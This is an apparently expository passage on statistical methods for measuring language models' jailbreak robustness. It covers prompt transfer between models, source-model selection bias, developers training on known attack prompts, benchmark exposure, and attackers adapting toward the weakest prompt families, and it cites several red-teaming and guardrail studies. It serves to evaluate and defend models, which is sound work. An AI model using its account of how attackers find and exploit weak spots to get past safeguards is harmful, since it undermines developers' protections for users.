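Sending every model the same prompts avoids selecting prompts by source model. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sent 10,329 prompts to each of 20 open models from three families and collected ten replies per prompt. For each pair of models, they ranked the prompts by the average harmfulness of one model's replies and used the ranking to predict which prompts would succeed at least once in ten replies from the other. They measured how similarly the two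 models represent 10,000 harmless prompts by comparing each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in the two models. The predictions had a high AUC for some dissimilar pairs, but no highly similar pair had a low AUC. The relation between similarity and AUC was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This similarity score could help with a new, untested model, because computing it requires no harmful prompts. It does require access to the model's internal activations, which rules out most commercial models.

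### Adding the source model to the fit

If the log names the model on which testers found each prompt, a latent-factor model can include a source effect:

$$\text{log-odds}_{ij} = a_j(b_j - \theta_i) + s\,O_{ij}$$

where O is 1 if testers found prompt j on model i, and 0 otherwise. The number s measures how much more often a model fails its own prompts than its robustness and their difficulty would predict. In the example with two equally robust models, A's log-odds of failing the selected prompts are 0.65 higher than B's. If the log also has prompts selected against B, where the gap is reversed, the fit can set s to 0.65 and give both models the same θ. With prompts from A alone, it can't distinguish a source effect from a real difference in robustness.

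If the log keeps only successful attacks, the fit must exclude the verdict that put each prompt in the log and should use the replays instead. That verdict could only have been a model failure, so it adds no information beyond the fact that testers kept the prompt.

Testers' decision to keep the prompt is still evidence about its difficulty, so the fit needs a separate prior for each source model. A transfer table helps set these priors. Before anyone replays it on Opus, a new attack found on Qwen3 VL would start with a predicted rate near 0% there, while one found on Sonnet 4.5 would start above 10%. These starting rates are somewhat informative as long as testers selected the new attack in the same way as the ones in the table.

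One shared s is too simple if attacks also transfer easily within a model family. A second term could cover other models in the source's family, but few logs have enough replays to estimate a separate effect for every pair of models. The source label can also mislead, because an attack adapted from a success on another model has two sources. Testers should record which earlier prompt a new one came from, as well as the model it first worked on.

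Selecting prompts with several models at once reduces the problem at the start. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes building safety benchmarks with a small group of development models and reports that using several makes the benchmark more effective. The prompts may still be unusually hard for the models in that group.

Publication can add another round of selection. To limit misuse, Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 of their attacks, which all worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. A table built from those 95 would show every closed model as perfectly robust.

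### When developers train on the record

A source effect makes prompts look too dangerous for the model on which testers found them. Training a model on known prompts has the opposite effect. For example, a developer might train a new model on a set of old prompts with b = 0. The model then fails those prompts 2% of the time, but it fails fresh variants, also with b = 0, 40% of the time. A Rasch fit to its results on the old prompts alone gives the model θ = 3.9 and predicts a 2% failure rate on the variants too. If testers refit the difficulties using only models trained this way, the old prompts look mild.

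*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) calls it natural for developers to train this way, but warns that hand-written attacks cover too narrow a range, so the new model may still fail on unseen attacks in the same scenario. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes the effect on benchmarks. Newer models increasingly refuse prompts calibrated to older ones, so the benchmark separates models less well.

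*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrails, the filters that screen prompts for chat models. The filter that did best on 1,300 public prompts classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Sampling error on the smaller set is about 4 points, too little to explain the drop. The cause is less clear. The new prompts hide their intent in context, whereas the public ones are openly harmful, so the new ones may have been harder for any filter, even one that wasn't trained on the public sets.

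A failure predictor can include a term for exposure, which lowers the predicted failure rate when a prompt was public before the model's training ended. Estimating this term requires testing the same model on new variants that were not in its training data. A publication date also shows only that the model may have been trained on the prompt.

Keeping prompts private is another option. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) withholds material that would help attackers or let developers train against the test, and gives independent reviewers controlled access. But the developer of a hosted model still receives the prompts when the test runs. Withholding prompts also doesn't hide the test's style. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) hypothesizes that models may improve by learning a benchmark's format, without having seen any of its items.

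Refreshing the prompts helps with exposure and familiar wording. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of their competition through August 2026. But if every round uses entirely new prompts, the table is disconnected again, and we can't compare a model with its successor. Running the new prompts on the old model reconnects the table, but this isn't possible if the developer has withdrawn that model. Reusing some old prompts also reconnects it, but unreliably, because the successor may have trained on them.

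### The next prompts depend on the last replies

Even without new training, a model's failure rate can change because attackers learn. For example, if a model fails 30% of the time on one family of prompts and 1% of the time on each of nine others, attackers who try all ten equally succeed 3.9% of the time. Once they notice the weak family and draw 80% of their prompts from it, they succeed about 24% of the time. The overall rate rises because the mix of columns has changed, even though the failure rate in each cell is the same. Attackers can also write prompts from an eleventh family, which has no column in the table.

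A random held-out test doesn't detect this, because its hidden cells come from the same mix as the visible ones. Splitting by date is a better check. We fit the predictor to records up to some date and test it on prompts that first appeared later. To test only new ideas, we give each variant the date of its earliest related prompt. We should separately score new prompts on old models, old prompts on new models, and new prompts on new models, because attackers' learning affects the first, developers' training affects the second, and both affect the third.

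Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, used such a split for a detector that flags jailbreak prompts. Their data contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

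The detector had to recognise jailbreaks, which is a different task from predicting which models fail on them. Piet and colleagues also drew many of their jailbreaks from a website in proportion to users' votes, so later months probably still contained popular old ones, which would make the drift look smaller. They assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. A split by date captures only the adaptation that happened during the recorded period, not how attackers will respond to a defence that developers introduce later. A single new idea could also make the next month much worse than any past one.

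### One rate for the set and another for the attacker

Because attackers adapt, a single failure rate can't describe a model's safety. Testers can report two figures instead. The first is the failure rate on a fixed, dated set of prompts, reported with the number of attempts and the rule used to select the prompts. This rate is useful for comparing models, but only on those prompts and only until developers train on them.

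The second is the highest success rate that an adaptive attacker reached, along with the effort it took. The Gemini report gives such figures for automated attacks that revised their text in response to the model. In every setting, at least one of three methods found a text that worked in over 70% of 500 test conversations with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defences against such attacks. The report also counts the queries each method needed to find its best text.

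Even this figure is biased slightly upward, because the researchers picked the text that scored best on the test conversations. Each method produced fewer than 20 candidates. If 20 candidates all had a true rate of 70%, the best of them would score about 74% on 500 conversations by luck. Scoring the chosen text on a fresh set of conversations would remove this small bias.

The result is only a lower bound on what a persistent attacker could achieve, and a program may find nothing just because its attacks are weak. Dziemian and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%. In their own competition, successes against each model kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, even for the most robust models, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked.
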